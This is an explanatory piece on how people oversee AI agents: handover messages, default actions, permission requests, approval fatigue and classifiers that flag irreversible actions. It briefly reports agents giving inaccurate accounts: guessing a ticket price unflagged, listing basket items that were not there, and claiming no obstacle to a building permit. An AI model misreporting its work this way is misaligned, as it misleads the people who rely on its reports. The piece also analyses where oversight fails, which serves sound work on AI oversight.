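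Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six runs the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed. In another task the log listed three items in a shopping basket that held two, and the user believed it.

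Several participants found the logs long and repetitive. One said that if they didn't check right away, it was "hard for me to go back".

Better summaries have helped only a little. In a second study, 12 people judged finished runs from different summaries. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time from a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time from a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People misled by the flowchart often said the process looked reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list. It helped people find errors faster, but they were hardly more accurate overall, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.

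KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much effort a good note saves in *Handoff Debt*. They interrupted a coding agent partway through 75 tasks and had another agent continue from the same files. Some successors received only the files, while others also got the full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields. All three kinds of account cut the typical number of steps, by 20 to 59%, but raised the share of tasks solved by only 1 to 15 percentage points.

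The successors were AI models, which can take in a long log in seconds. The log typically added about 80,000 characters to what the successor had to read, or about 13,000 words, which would take a person nearly an hour. Logs of longer runs can contain thousands of steps. The structured note added fewer than 3,000 characters, which a person could read in about two minutes. The original tasks were of a kind rated at 15 minutes to four hours of human work, so a person might do better to start again than to read the log.

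### What a handover message should contain

When the captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit, his two colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control. An agent has time to prepare a better message if something has made the situation safe first. The table shows what that message might contain if the database move from the previous section stopped in batch 41.

| Part | Example | Evidence |
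|---|---|---|
| Current state | Batches 1 to 40 are in the new database. A script has discarded the partial copy of batch 41 and unlocked its accounts. The old database is still open | Agents saved effort with notes that included this |
| Done and not done | Payments for batches 1 to 40 are complete. No login emails have gone out | The same notes |
| Uncertain | Two charges in batch 41 got no reply | Included in the same notes. A list of assumptions also helped people find errors faster |
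| Deadline | Decide by 10:30, because the old database is exposed until then | None of these experiments varied it |
| Default if nobody answers | At 10:30 a script closes the old database and keeps both copies | None of these experiments varied it |

KC and Budathoki compared whole notes, so we don't know which fields affected the results. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) also lists commitments, which matter if the agent has already promised a customer a refund.

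Medicine has better evidence that people benefit. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) cites research on I-PASS, a standard format for handovers between hospital shifts. Hospitals that introduced it had significantly fewer medical errors and less preventable harm. Bishop and colleagues also argue that a list of facts isn't enough. For example, someone taking over needs to know that a door is locked, that this blocks the next step, and that they will soon need the key.

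One study used 13 interrupted tasks to test who should supply the facts in a handoff report. Reports that combined system records with the outgoing worker's own account preserved more useful information than either source alone. Checking the two against each other also led to much less misinformation than asking a language model to summarise both. However, the study only scored the reports, and nobody tried to finish a task from them.

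Software should therefore fill in the state of an agent's task directly from the database and payment records, and the model should add its reasons and doubts. The handover message should show any conflict between the records and the model's account. The agent that found no obstacle to the building permit would then have had to send that claim with a record showing that the fire inspection had to be repeated.

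What an agent does by default when nobody replies matters most when nobody is at work, just as a level 3 car's automatic stop matters most when the driver is asleep. The default should leave things no worse if the person never replies. "Go ahead unless someone objects" fails this test because it treats silence as approval.

### How often should an agent ask?

The aquarium study supports having agents ask questions more often. Users rarely specify everything, the agent fills the gaps with guesses, and people are bad at finding those guesses afterwards. Many participants wanted more clarifying questions, preferably grouped into one interruption. Anthropic also argues that developers should train models to stop when they are unsure. In the company's usage data, Claude Code asked clarifying questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest.

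One reason for an AI agent to ask for permission less often is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Some people then turn the requests off, as pilots might have done with a ground-collision system that annoyed them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

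These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. Only the user knows the answer to "Do you live in Washington state?", and they can't give it by clicking "approve". When the question is "May I run this command?", the software often understands the command better than the user does. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of single actions. Some plan rejections will be matters of taste, but they show that people do engage with a plan. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that much of their oversight happened before the agent started work.

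For permission requests, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the choice as a balance between the cost of interrupting people and the risk of letting the agent act alone. If p is the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, q the chance that the person catches it, and k the cost of interrupting them, the agent should ask when

> q × p × L > k

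Suppose an agent is about to email 10,000 customers, with a 1 in 100 chance of a mistake that would cost £20,000. If the person asked to check the email catches 17% of mistakes, as testers did early in a session, asking saves £34 on average. If the person has already handled 50 routine requests and now catches 5%, asking saves £10. Each routine request has then reduced that saving by an average of 48p, and has also taken 8 seconds of the person's time, worth about 10p. If a routine action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing £100 of damage, asking about it can save at most 1p on average.

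An agent should therefore ask permission rarely, mainly for actions that could do serious harm or would be hard to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends explicit rules for payments, deletions, credentials, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its developer service are irreversible.

Software has to recognise those eight irreversible actions. Yan built a classifier that reads descriptions of an agent's tools, and tested it on a deliberately difficult set. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and stopped 4% of the others. At those rates, about one of the eight actions would go through without the person being asked, and the person would get about 47 requests, 40 of them needless. That is far fewer than 1,000, but someone running 20 such agents would get about 940,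 almost as many as before.

Asking for approval less often also doesn't help if the person would miss the danger anyway. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, which assumes that they read a few important requests much more carefully than its testers did. A company can test whether its own staff do, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists ways to measure how well people oversee agents. One test would be to mix occasional fake dangerous requests in with the real ones and tell people afterwards whether they caught them. If people usually approve the fakes, the company should replace the approval request with a block, a delay or a way to undo the action.
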